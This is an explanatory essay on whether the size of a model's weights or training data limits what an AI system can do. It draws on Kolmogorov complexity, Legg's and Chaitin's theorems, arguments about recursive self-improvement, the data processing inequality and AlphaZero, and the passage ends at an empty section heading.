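# Whether parameter counts or dataset sizes bound what an AI system can do

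## The argument from description length

The argument from description length is an attempt to find a limit on artificial intelligence by counting bits. A trained AI model is a file of finite size that a training program computed from a finite dataset. According to a theorem of information theory, a short description cannot produce an arbitrarily complex output. Some people conclude that the size of the file or the dataset limits what an AI system can do. The argument appears in technical papers and online debates, and every version depends heavily on what exactly "size", "complex" and "limit" mean.

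### Models and the systems around them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers set during training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the network works through billions or trillions of examples, called the training data, and when it makes a mistake an algorithm adjusts the strengths to improve its performance. Each adjustable number is a parameter, and together the parameters are called the weights. (Some glossaries use "weights" only for the connection strengths and count a few other learned numbers as parameters only, but the difference does not matter for counting bits.) After training, developers normally freeze the weights, so the model uses the same file to answer every user's question.

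A computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, called its numerical precision. At 16 bits, a parameter can take 65,536 values. Developers often round parameters to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. The length of the file is the number of parameters times the precision.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" may break into "un", "believe" and "able" (USCC, *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026). The model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next. Its context is everything it reads while it works, including the user's prompt, any retrieved text and its own earlier output. Many models can also call tools, which are outside programs or data sources such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and the results then enter the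 context. The scaffolding is the software that prompts the model repeatedly, keeps its notes and runs its tool calls. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

The figure of 17 bits per token is based on a vocabulary of about 130,000 distinct tokens, because 17 bits can distinguish 131,072 items.

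| Object | Calculation | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 8 × 10^9 × 16 | 1.28 × 10^11 | 16 GB |
| The same weights at 4 bits each | 8 × 10^9 × 4 | 3.2 × 10^10 | 4 GB |
| A context of a million tokens | 10^6 × 17 | 1.7 × 10^7 | about 2 MB |
| A training set of ten trillion tokens | 10^13 × 17 | 1.7 × 10^14 | about 21 TB |

So the full million-token context is about 7,500 times smaller than the 16-bit weights, and the training set is about 1,300 times larger.

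### Kolmogorov complexity

The length of a file is a crude measure of what it contains. A file of 128 billion zeros is as long as the weights in the first row, yet one line of code can print it. Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), corrects for this. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, sets out the standard definition. Take a programming language U and write U(p) for the output of program p. Then

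K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of p. (Milovanov writes C for this quantity and keeps K for a close variant, which differs from it by at most a logarithmic term.)

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. If x is a novel and y is the same novel with one word changed, K(x) is large but K(x|y) is tiny, because the program only has to correct that word.

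The choice of programming language changes the complexity of x by at most a constant. For any language L, someone can write an interpreter in Python, with a length of M bits. Putting that interpreter in front of an L program that prints x gives a Python program that prints x. The Python complexity of x therefore exceeds its L complexity by at most M bits, and M is the same for every x. A Python interpreter written in L gives a similar bound in the other direction. A one-megabyte interpreter would shift complexities by at most 8 million bits, which is a lot for a short message but less than a hundredth of one percent of the 16 GB of weights.

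The digits of pi show that a very long string can have low complexity. A million random decimal digits take about 3.3 million bits to write down. The first million digits of pi look just as irregular, but a program of a few hundred characters can compute them from a known series. The program must also specify how many digits to compute, which takes about 20 bits for a million digits and about 40 for a trillion. The complexity of the output therefore grows only with the logarithm of its length.

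Few strings have descriptions much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but far fewer short programs, so fewer than one string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself. The shortest program for a typical string does little more than print a stored copy of it.

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, but the length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a language model provides such bounds for text. If the model gives the next token a probability of one half, a suitable code uses one bit for it; at a probability of 1/1,024, it uses ten. For a text x that follows a prompt c, the total number of bits is an upper bound on K(x|c), provided that the decoder has the same model. Ordinary prose is predictable, so it takes well under 17 bits a token.

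### What N bits can select

A model is more than a single string because it responds to any input. The definition also extends to functions, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) takes the complexity of a function to be the length of the shortest program that computes it.

Once the program that runs the network is fixed, including its rule for choosing the next token, each setting of the weights produces one behaviour, meaning a complete assignment of outputs to inputs. (If the program chooses at random, as most chatbots do, the random digits count as part of the input.) A file of N bits has 2^N possible settings, so it can select among at most 2^N behaviours, or fewer if different settings behave alike. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use the same count as a foundation of learning theory: at most 2^k predictors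 can have a description of k bits or less, and the description length of a network is proportional to its parameter count times the bits per parameter.

There are more than 2^N conceivable behaviours, even when N is 128 billion. For example, there are 2^37, or about 1.37 × 10^11, possible yes-or-no questions of 37 bits each, a little more than two tokens. A table of answers needs one bit for each question, which makes it longer than the 16-bit weights of the 8-billion-parameter model. All the possible settings of those weights can therefore reproduce only a tiny fraction of the possible tables.

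In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use this count to make a claim about large language models, which they call the "Kolmogorov complexity bottleneck". Programs of c bits can describe only on the order of 2^c functions, whereas the number of functions on inputs of up to n symbols grows without limit as n rises. For large enough n, almost every function is therefore more complex than a model with a complexity of c bits, and if the correct answers follow such a function, the model must get at least one wrong. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that a model with finite parameters has to compress what it learns, and that compression causes errors, especially on arbitrary items such as specific dates and the attributes of obscure people or things.

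### The argument in steps

In its general form the argument runs as follows.

1. The weights of a model are finite, with a length of N bits.
2. A model that works alone computes its output from the weights, together with a short prompt and a fixed program that runs the network.
3. Therefore the output cannot be much more complex than the weights.
4. Demanding tasks need complex outputs.
5. Therefore the size of the weights limits the model's ability.

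Step 3 rests on a basic property of Kolmogorov complexity, which Milovanov lists among the standard ones: for any fixed computation there is a constant that limits how much the computation can add to the complexity of its input. The proof is a construction. Take the shortest program for the input, append the code of the computation, and the result is a program for the output. Applied to a model, this gives

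K(output) ≤ N + (length of the prompt) + c,

where c covers the running program and a few bits of bookkeeping. That program can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, which the AI researcher released in February 2026, is a single file of 200 lines of Python that both trains and runs a small language model of the GPT type, and Karpathy writes of the rest of the field's software that "everything else is just efficiency". At a generous 100 characters a line, 200 lines come to 160,000 bits. Even a prompt of a million tokens would raise the total for the 8-billion-parameter model by little more than a hundredth of one percent. On this count nearly all the room for complexity is in the weights.

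Step 4 is a premise about tasks that does not follow from the mathematics in steps 1 to 3. Its defenders usually argue from prediction. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* reports a Twitter user's argument that intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions and the world is complex, so a program that predicts more of the world must itself be more complex. The user meant this as a proof that no program can write a more intelligent successor, and Shane Legg had proved a related theorem about predictors in 2006. The simpler argument about file size relies on the same premise.

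### The same argument for data

The weights are themselves the output of a computation. A training program starts from random numbers, reads the dataset and adjusts the parameters until it stops. Anyone who has the dataset and the program, along with the seed that generates the random numbers, can in principle run the training again and obtain the same file. The inequality therefore applies once more:

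K(weights) ≤ (length of the dataset) + (length of the training program) + (length of the seed) + c.

The training program can again be short, as in Karpathy's 200-line example, and a seed is even shorter, so almost everything complex in the weights must come from the data. The dataset therefore limits the complexity of the weights, which limits the complexity of the output. If demanding tasks need complex outputs, the dataset also limits ability. A counterpart in statistics is the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else.

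"Dataset" here means everything that enters the computation from outside, because all of it counts towards the description length. After a model's main training, developers refine it with human ratings, text from other models, and rewards for answers that a checking program accepts, and these count too.

The complexity of a model's weights thus has two upper limits, the length of the weights file and the length of what went into producing it, and the smaller one applies. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, the file is far smaller, so the model has to leave out most of the detail. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) treats a language model as a practical approximation of the best possible compressor of its training data. According to the paper, an efficient compressor with limited capacity would first store frequent regularities such as syntax, then common knowledge,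 then increasingly rare facts, and would leave out the rest.

With little data, the relation reverses. Suppose somebody trains the 8-billion-parameter network from scratch on just a million tokens. The file still occupies 16 GB, but roughly 2 MB of text and a short script are enough to regenerate it, so its complexity is at most about 17 million bits plus the program and the seed. An estimate based on model size alone would overstate the file's complexity by a factor of thousands.

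### Three meanings of "bound"

People who say that size bounds an AI system may have in mind any of three different quantities: the number of independent facts it holds, the complexity of the outputs it can produce, or how well it performs a task.

An independent fact can't be worked out from other facts, so a system must store it or look it up. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) models such facts as questions whose answers are drawn at random. With ten possible answers, each fact needs log2(10), or about 3.32 bits, so a memory of 160 bits holds about 48 of them without error. This is a high estimate because it leaves out the bits needed to record which question each answer belongs to. If 96 facts must share the same 160 bits, the paper's formula implies an error rate of at least 26 percent on facts the system has seen. By the same calculation, 1.28 × 10^11 bits could hold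 at most about 39 billion facts with ten possible answers each, though researchers measure a storage capacity of only a few bits per parameter in real networks. The paper also shows that if one stored fact settles the answers to several questions by known rules, the same memory covers several times as many questions.

The inequality in step 3 limits the complexity of an output, meaning the length of its shortest description. It does not limit the output's own length or usefulness. A model of modest size can print digits of pi for as long as its computer runs and stay within the limit, but a long list of random digits soon exceeds it unless the digits come from outside the system.

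The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines "capabilities" as the range of tasks that a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Scoring that performance means comparing the system's behaviour with a standard, which may be strict or loose. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) uses a strict standard, the lowest possible perplexity. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts the answers that actually occur. An AI whose description is shorter than the complexity of the true distribution of answers cannot reproduce that distribution, so it cannot reach the lowest possible perplexity. The paper presents this as the most naive bound available because it does not clearly relate description length to perplexity above that minimum.

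An answer, the method that produces it, and the full table of answers to similar questions can have very different description lengths. The correct answer to a hard yes-or-no question is a single bit. A system might give it from a stored fact, or work it out by a procedure that also answers countless other questions. The table of correct answers to all such questions could be nearly random, or it could be like the digits of pi, which never end but can be generated by a short program.

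## What the theorems on description length prove

### The bound on outputs

The inequality behind step 3 takes its simplest form for a program that works in isolation. Let p be a deterministic program that takes no input, prints a string x and stops. A short routine can run the shortest program that prints the code of p, which has K(p) bits, and then run the code it prints. The two together output x, so

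K(x) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is the length of the routine. The same routine works for every p and every x, so c does not grow with the running time or the length of the output.

The bound also holds for programs that rewrite themselves, with each version printing the code of the next. The first version and the number of generations are enough to describe any later version. This gives a tighter bound than applying the inequality once per generation, which would add c each time. Counting a million generations takes only 20 bits, so the description length of the millionth version exceeds that of the first by at most about 20 bits plus a constant.

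The bound applies only to deterministic programs. A one-line program that tosses a fair coin a million times and prints the results has a complexity of perhaps a few hundred bits, but its output almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Chatbots that pick tokens at random can exceed the bound in the same way, given enough text. If the random digits come from a software generator, only its short starting seed adds to the complexity. This extra complexity isn't a gain in ability, since the coin tosses are about as complex as a string of that length can be and still don't answer any question.

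An output can have low complexity and still contain a great deal. A few lines of code can list all binary strings in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and so on. Left running, the program eventually prints every proof, every novel and the weights of every possible model. The list up to a given length is very simple, yet most of the long strings in it are far more complex than the whole list, because a program that prints just one of them must also specify which one. The 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to physics. If the laws of nature fit into 500 bits, a program of about that size could generate the entire universe, but a program that prints only the Earth must also specify the Earth's location.

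The list of all strings is useless to someone who wants a proof, because picking out an arbitrary string of a million bits takes about a million bits. But computers can check formal proofs, so a program can go through the list and stop at the first valid proof of a given theorem. The program contains only the theorem's statement, the checker and a counting loop. Every provable theorem therefore has a proof that is at most a constant more complex than the theorem's statement, however long the proof is. The search would take impractically long, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time.

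Even without this trick, the bound allows a model to print a long proof. A proof of 1.5 million characters, about 750 pages, takes up 3 million bits if good compression brings it down to 2 bits per character. The 16 GB of weights in the 8-billion-parameter model hold 1.28 × 10^11 bits, some 40,000 times as many, and even a network of 190,000 parameters at 16 bits each would have a long enough file. To reach the limit, the larger model would have to print, without any input, more than 40,000 such proofs with nothing in common that a compressor could exploit. The bound gives no information about whether the model can find such a proof.

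### Predictors that must learn every sequence

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves a theorem that connects the complexity of a prediction program with what it can learn. Legg considers endless sequences of binary digits that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the first n digits and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is correct. Legg sets no limit on how many digits the predictor may read or how long it may compute.

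Under these generous rules, a simple predictor can learn some sequences at every level of complexity (Lemma 3.2 in the paper). The program that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that begins with a random string and then contains only zeros. Legg also mentions sequences that repeat a block. Suppose a random block of a billion digits repeats endlessly. The sequence then has a complexity of about a billion bits, but a predictor of a few lines can learn it by finding the shortest repeating block that fits all the digits so far and using it to guess the next one. Once the predictor has read the block twice, it makes no more mistakes. Its code can be this short because it contains only a rule for using the billion bits, which come from the observations.

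Every predictor nevertheless fails completely on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor (Lemma 3.3). The proof builds this sequence one binary digit at a time, making each digit the opposite of what the predictor p guesses after reading the digits so far. A predictor that first guesses 0 and then repeats the last digit it read will face the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, and get every digit wrong. The program that generates the sequence consists of p and a few lines that flip its guesses, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than p. If p guesses at random, the construction can choose whichever digit p is less likely to guess, and p will do little better than a coin toss.

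Now suppose that p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. The flipped sequence cannot be among them, so its complexity must be greater than n. Since it is at most a constant more complex than p, it follows that

K(p) > n − c.

This is Legg's Theorem 4.3. A predictor that learns all sequences up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of about n bits.

Legg also shows that about n bits are enough (Lemma 4.2). His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, finds one whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts the digit that program prints next. Some of the programs stall for ever, and no general method can identify them. Legg therefore builds into the predictor the number of programs that never stop printing. The predictor waits until that many have printed enough digits and ignores the rest. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits,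 so the number takes about n bits to write down, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity.

For a model with 128 billion bits of weights, the theorem implies that there is some sequence, with a complexity of little more than 128 billion bits, that the model will never learn to predict, even with endless data and computing time. This limit is stronger than the bound on outputs because observations do not remove it. But it only rules out learning every sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor that fails on one contrived sequence may still learn every sequence that anyone cares about.

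The theorem also sets only an upper limit. *Complexity and Intelligence* discusses a parallel result for the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. A program that solves it for all programs up to a certain size must be about that size itself. Adding complexity to a program does not necessarily extend the range of problems it can solve, since random bits add complexity too. The author would expect a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with 500 states to fall far short of solving the problem for all machines of 500 states, and would be astonished if it solved the problem for all machines of 50.

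Legg shows that the sequences that demand complex predictors are extraordinarily hard to compute (Lemma 6.2). A single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can print within 2^n steps, at least from some point on. After reading n digits, it runs each program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, finds the first whose output matches those digits, and predicts that program's next digit. The limit at the 300th digit is about 2 × 10^90 steps, so the theorem depends on sequences that nobody could compute in practice. The short predictor is just as impractical because it runs so many programs for so long. Legg adds that the bit-flipping argument also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, since flipping a digit takes almost no time. A predictor with limited computing time therefore fails on some sequence that takes hardly longer to compute than its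 own guesses, but this limit involves computing time as well as file size.

### Chaitin's theorem and the weight of axioms

Legg's final theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. For any consistent formal system rich enough to express statements about them, there is a number m, on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices, such that when n is greater than m, no proof in the system can establish that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity n, even though such predictors exist. Legg modelled his argument on an incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s. Many readers took Chaitin's theorem to mean that simple axioms can yield only simple theorems, which would seriously limit any small system that reasons.

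*On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) states that every formal theory that includes basic arithmetic has a constant c such that the theory cannot prove "K(w) > c" for any particular string w, where K(w) is the complexity of w. This assumes that the theory proves no false statements of this kind. Only finitely many strings have a complexity of c or less, so the statement is true of all the others, but the theory cannot prove it for any of them.

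The proof uses a program that searches through all the proofs of the theory for one that establishes K(w) > c for some w, and then prints that w. The number c can be larger than the length of the program, because writing a large number such as a billion into a program takes only a few dozen bits. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than c would print w, which the theory had just proved impossible. The search must therefore run forever. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that any particular 6,000-bit string has a complexity above 5,000, even though almost all of them do.

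Chaitin wanted to conclude more broadly that nobody can derive "a twenty-pound theorem" from "ten pounds of axioms". *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) traces this "heuristic principle" to 1974 and states it as a condition on any way of weighing theories and sentences: no theory may prove a sentence heavier than itself. With a model's parameters in place of axioms and its answers in place of theorems, the principle becomes the argument that a small model cannot reach complex conclusions.

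If weight means Kolmogorov complexity, the principle is false. Elementary arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n. If n has a million random digits, the theorem has a complexity of more than 3 million bits, although the axioms fit on a page. Don Fallis made the general point in 1996. A theory proves infinitely many theorems, but only finitely many strings are simpler than the theory, so infinitely many of its theorems must be more complex than it is. This does not conflict with the bound on outputs. A short program can list all the theorems, just as the counting program lists all strings, but picking out one theorem takes additional bits, which in this example encode the digits of n.

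Chaitin conceded in 1992 that axioms can yield theorems of any complexity. He claimed instead that a theory cannot prove that a specific object is much more complex than the theory's axioms. Salehi remarks that this claim merely restates the incompleteness theorem.

Van Lambalgen and Raatikainen both argued that the constant c does not measure a theory's power. Michiel van Lambalgen, a logician, objected in 1989 that the complexity of the axioms is not a good measure of information. He pointed to an endless series of ever stronger theories, between ordinary arithmetic and set theory, that all have the same smallest possible c. Raatikainen showed that this smallest value depends on how the programs are numbered. It is set by the first program in the numbering that never halts but that the theory cannot prove never halts. For any string w, the theory cannot rule out that this program will eventually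 print w, so it cannot prove that any string has a complexity above the program's number. Raatikainen constructed one numbering for which the constant is zero for every sound theory from a very weak arithmetic up to ZFC, and another for which it is as large as one likes.

Raatikainen grants that these numberings are bizarre, and a defender of Chaitin could insist on a natural one. His other examples do not depend on numbering. A long list of equations of the form n = n, with n chosen at random, is a very complex set of axioms, yet all of it follows from the single axiom that everything equals itself. The axioms of primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of finite calculation, appear to be more complex than those of ZFC, which proves vastly more. Adding elaborate definitions to a theory can also make its axioms as complex as one likes without adding any new facts. Raatikainen traces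 the mistake to confusing a sentence with what it is about. A short sentence can attribute enormous complexity to a string, just as the six-letter word "Boston" can name a city of hundreds of thousands of people.

In 2005 two computer scientists, Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, tried to rescue the principle with a different measure:

δ(x) = K(x) − (length of x).

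Long equations such as n + 1 = 1 + n now cause no trouble, because their length grows at least as fast as their complexity. Calude and Jürgensen proved that for each suitable theory there is a number N such that no theorem has a δ above N. Theorems obey the grammar of a formal language, which makes them compressible enough that their complexity cannot exceed their length by more than a constant. But false sentences obey the same grammar, so this reasoning does not separate what a theory can prove from what it cannot. They also caution that the smallest such N does not measure a theory's power.

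Salehi raises another objection to the repair. Suppose some sentence S had a δ well above N. The sentence "if a contradiction holds, then S" is only a few symbols longer, so its δ would also exceed N. But it is a logical truth, so every theory proves it. So either no sentence exceeds the limit, in which case the limit rules nothing out, or some provable sentences exceed it.

Salehi also gives a general reason why no count of bits can work. Every theory proves a logical truth, so under the principle logical truths must have the lowest weight. A contradiction proves everything, so it must have the highest. Whole-number weights therefore have a minimum and a maximum and can take only finitely many values, whereas complexity in bits has no maximum. Some crude scales do satisfy the principle, such as one that assigns 0 to logical truths and 1 to everything else, but they give little information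 about a theory's strength. Grenet (2009), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, looked for further measures with the properties of δ. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, defended part of Chaitin's interpretation, though by Salehi's account Porter settled for a much weaker statement than the original principle.

Chaitin's theorem implies that an AI system reasoning from a fixed set of axioms cannot prove that a particular long string is highly complex. Human mathematicians who rely on the same axioms cannot prove it either. This limit does not stop anyone from deriving long and difficult theorems about other subjects.

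### The argument against self-improvement

Anton Troynikov, the Twitter user whose argument about prediction was an example of step 4, used the bound on outputs to argue that recursive self-improvement is impossible. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better successor, which builds a better one still. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes his reasoning that a self-improving program would have to write a successor more complex than itself, and that no program can do this.

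A program that receives nothing from outside cannot write a much more complex successor. Even a long chain of successors gains only the few bits needed to count the generations. The weak point is the premise that a better predictor must be more complex. Troynikov argues that if a simpler program predicted equally well, the complexity of the original would not have been minimal. But K(p) is the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly like p, including all of p's mistakes, not the shortest that predicts as well as p.

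A commenter on the post gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred observed points of its path and draws straight lines between them. Another computes a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. If each point consists of a time, a distance and a height, stored as 32-bit numbers, the hundred points take 9,600 bits. The parabola needs only five such numbers, or 160 bits, and predicts better. The post makes the same point about reasoning. A short program can specify an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, at least if computing time is no concern, while a flawed reasoner's errors may form an elaborate pattern that takes many bits to describe.

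Another commenter defends Troynikov by assuming that the original program is the shortest that predicts to a given standard. Any program that predicts better must then be at least as long, because it also meets the lower standard. The defence is valid, but it applies to very few programs. Nobody has reason to believe that a program written by people, or weights trained from random starting values, are the shortest possible for their level of performance. All other programs have room to improve without becoming more complex.

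The theorems leave more room for improvements in speed. If a program needs a century for a calculation and its successor produces the same answers in an hour, the two have the same behaviour and hence the same complexity, but most people would call the successor an improvement. *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the more extreme example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, with some competition among them, and prints the winner. The winner cannot be much more complex than the rules of the contest, because those rules determine it, but it could be far more capable than its early ancestors. Printing it makes available something that was previously only implicit in the rules, and Kolmogorov complexity does not measure the computation this takes.

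Finally, the premise that nothing comes in from outside does not describe real AI systems, which read prompts, search results and measurements. Each of these adds information the system can use, and an interpreter of fixed length can run a program of any complexity that arrives as data. Troynikov is right about facts that can be observed but not deduced. If somebody tosses a coin and hides the result, a program can't work out whether it landed heads by rewriting its own code, and has to look at the coin.

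*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this dependence on outside information explicit. It examines a model that trains repeatedly on its own output to match a probability distribution. The process degenerates if the outside signal fades. The result does not apply to systems that continue to receive information from the world, though the paper maintains that popular forecasts of superintelligence usually assume little or no outside help. Even under that assumption, the result concerns only one method of training, and the paper proposes another, in which the system searches for programs that could have generated the data. The result is therefore evidence against one training method and does not support Troynikov's general claim.

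### From parameter counts to description lengths

All these theorems are about bits of description, but developers usually report the number of parameters. Converting between the two takes some care because description length also depends on the parameters' values. Wan (2025) notes in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* that a network with 10,000 parameters is very simple if they all equal 1 and far more complex if they are random.

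A parameter count puts an upper limit on a model's description length only if each parameter has fixed precision, as it does on real hardware. With unlimited precision, a single parameter could in theory hold an entire library in its digits.

Counting only the non-zero parameters can understate how much information they hold, because their positions carry information too. Suppose a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has exactly 1,000 entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The non-zero entries are all the same, so their values carry no information. But there are about 2^11,400 ways to place them, so their positions can encode about 11,400 bits, or more than 11 bits per non-zero entry.

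Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, turns this observation into a theorem. He studies networks that apply the same layers again and again in a loop, with a memory that grows as they run, so that they can carry out any computation a computer can. Each weight has a fixed precision. The weight norm measures how large the weights are in total, for example by adding up their squares. If all the non-zero weights have the smallest permitted size, the norm amounts to a count of them. Musat proves that the smallest norm with which such a network can compute a function f approaches, in suitable units,

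K(f) / log2 K(f)

as the function becomes more complex. Each non-zero weight thus accounts for a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the function's complexity.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Once the units that receive no input are removed from a network with m non-zero weights, at most about m units remain. Roughly log2 m bits are then enough to locate each weight within its row, and its value adds only a few more, so the whole description of the network takes about m × log2 m bits. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zeros of a large table like the one above. A small circuit steps through the rows and columns, reads out the program and passes it to another part of the network, which executes it.

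The formula holds in the limit, but at realistic sizes the correction is large. For a function with a complexity of 128 billion bits, the formula gives about 3.5 billion non-zero weights, while the table in Musat's construction would need about 8 billion. The table would have nearly 10^16 entries, almost all of them zero. The number of non-zero weights would greatly understate the network's description length, and the total number of parameters would overstate it by an even larger factor.

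Musat's theorem concerns the best possible network for a function, and he does not show that training finds it. The theorem also does not cover networks without a loop. If hardly any of a network's weights are zero, the pattern of zeros carries little information, and the natural upper limit on the description length is the parameter count times the precision. The theorem is still relevant to ordinary training because developers commonly use weight decay, a technique that keeps shrinking the weights unless fitting the data keeps them large. Musat uses the same description of the non-zero weights to derive a limit on the errors that a looped network makes on new examples. This limit depends on the norm and the number of training examples, so adding parameters that stay at zero does not change it.

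## Whether a dataset limits what can be learned from it

The dataset, together with a short training program and a seed, limits the complexity of a model's weights. A related theorem limits how much information about the world those weights can contain. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for computing time. It therefore doesn't show that computer-generated training data is worthless or that a model can't outperform the people whose work it learns from, though some people draw those conclusions.

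### The data processing inequality

The theorem treats information as a reduction in uncertainty. The entropy H(W) of an unknown quantity W is the average number of bits it takes to record its value, and H(W|X) is the average number for somebody who already knows X. The difference is the mutual information:

I(W;X) = H(W) − H(W|X).

Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss and X is the report of a witness who is right nine times out of ten. The toss has an entropy of 1 bit. After hearing the report, a listener still lacks about 0.47 bits on average, so the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss.

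A model's output comes at the end of a chain. The world produces the data, training turns the data into weights, and the weights produce the output. If each step depends on the world only through the step before it, the data processing inequality gives

I(world; output) ≤ I(world; weights) ≤ I(world; data).

No analysis of the witness's report can yield more than 0.53 bits about the toss. A second witness could supply more. A search engine that the model uses while producing its output could also supply more, because it adds another source of information about the world.

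This version of the inequality concerns averages over many possible worlds and datasets. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, which first appeared in 1984, proved a counterpart for individual objects, such as one particular dataset and one particular list of facts. He defines the information that x and y share as

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

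where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. If x and y have nothing in common, that program is about as long as two separate ones, and the shared information is close to zero. For any computation f, Levin proved that

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c,

where c depends on f but not on x or y. Random choices hardly help, since the chance that they add k bits of information about y is at most about 2^−k, up to a constant factor. As Levin puts it, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* sets the two versions side by side and notes that the one for individual objects needs subtler arguments and holds only up to a small tolerance.

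*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two conclusions people draw from such theorems. One is that synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates, adds nothing. If a language model writes a million exercises using only its own weights, the exercises cannot contain any information about the world that the weights lacked.

The other conclusion is that a model cannot surpass the process that produced its data. Developers train a language model to assign high probabilities to the training text. On average, no predictor can assign higher probabilities to that text than the process that generated it, so training seems able, at best, to copy that process. By this argument, a model that learns from human writing could not exceed human intelligence.

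### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2018, is a good test of both conclusions. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games.

AlphaZero begins with random weights and plays against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, using its network to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate the positions it reaches. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to favour the moves the search selected and to predict the winner more accurately, which makes later searches stronger. All the training games are synthetic, and the final network plays far better than the early versions that produced most of them.

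This process uses very little information from outside. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes and note that the learning algorithm is also a short program, whereas the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. Even ten million parameters take up 20 MB at 16 bits each, tens of thousands of times as much as the rules.

AlphaZero doesn't violate any of the theorems. The rules, the learning algorithm and a short seed are enough to regenerate the weights, so the weights have low Kolmogorov complexity even though the file is large. The network also contains no information about chess that the rules don't already determine. But the theorems assume an observer with unlimited computing time, and such an observer has nothing to learn about chess beyond the rules. A short program can follow every line of play to the end of the game, then work backwards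 to find the move with the best guaranteed result at each position. This method, called minimax, plays perfectly but is useless in practice because chess has more than 10^40 positions.

A player with limited time therefore needs something like AlphaZero's network, which is a much longer description of how to play well but gives an answer in a fraction of a second. Training the network took thousands of hours on Google's specialised AI chips, so for an observer with limited computing power, having the learning algorithm is very different from having its results.

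A simpler way for a model to surpass its sources is to combine them. Suppose three doctors each get a yes-or-no diagnosis right 80 percent of the time and make their errors independently. Their majority vote is then right about 90 percent of the time. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the vote to the information in all three diagnoses combined.

### Usable information

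An earlier attempt to include computing time came from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all programs that run fast enough. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average number of bits that any predictor in V needs to record Y when it is given X, and H_V(Y) is the same without X. The usable information, or V-information, is

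I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the two can differ enormously. Suppose a spy intercepts encrypted messages about an enemy's plans and knows the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to the recipient. With unlimited time, the spy could work out the secret key and read the messages, so they have the same mutual information with the plans as the plain text does. But their usable information is close to zero for any realistic reader, and decrypting them increases it.

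Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that processing only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since processing can increase usable information but not ordinary mutual information. A system with limited time depends on usable information.

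Finzi and colleagues see two gaps in this measure. It limits the time spent using a predictor but not the time spent finding one. It also measures how unpredictable the data remain, whereas they want to know how much a learner had to absorb to predict the data.

### Epiplexity

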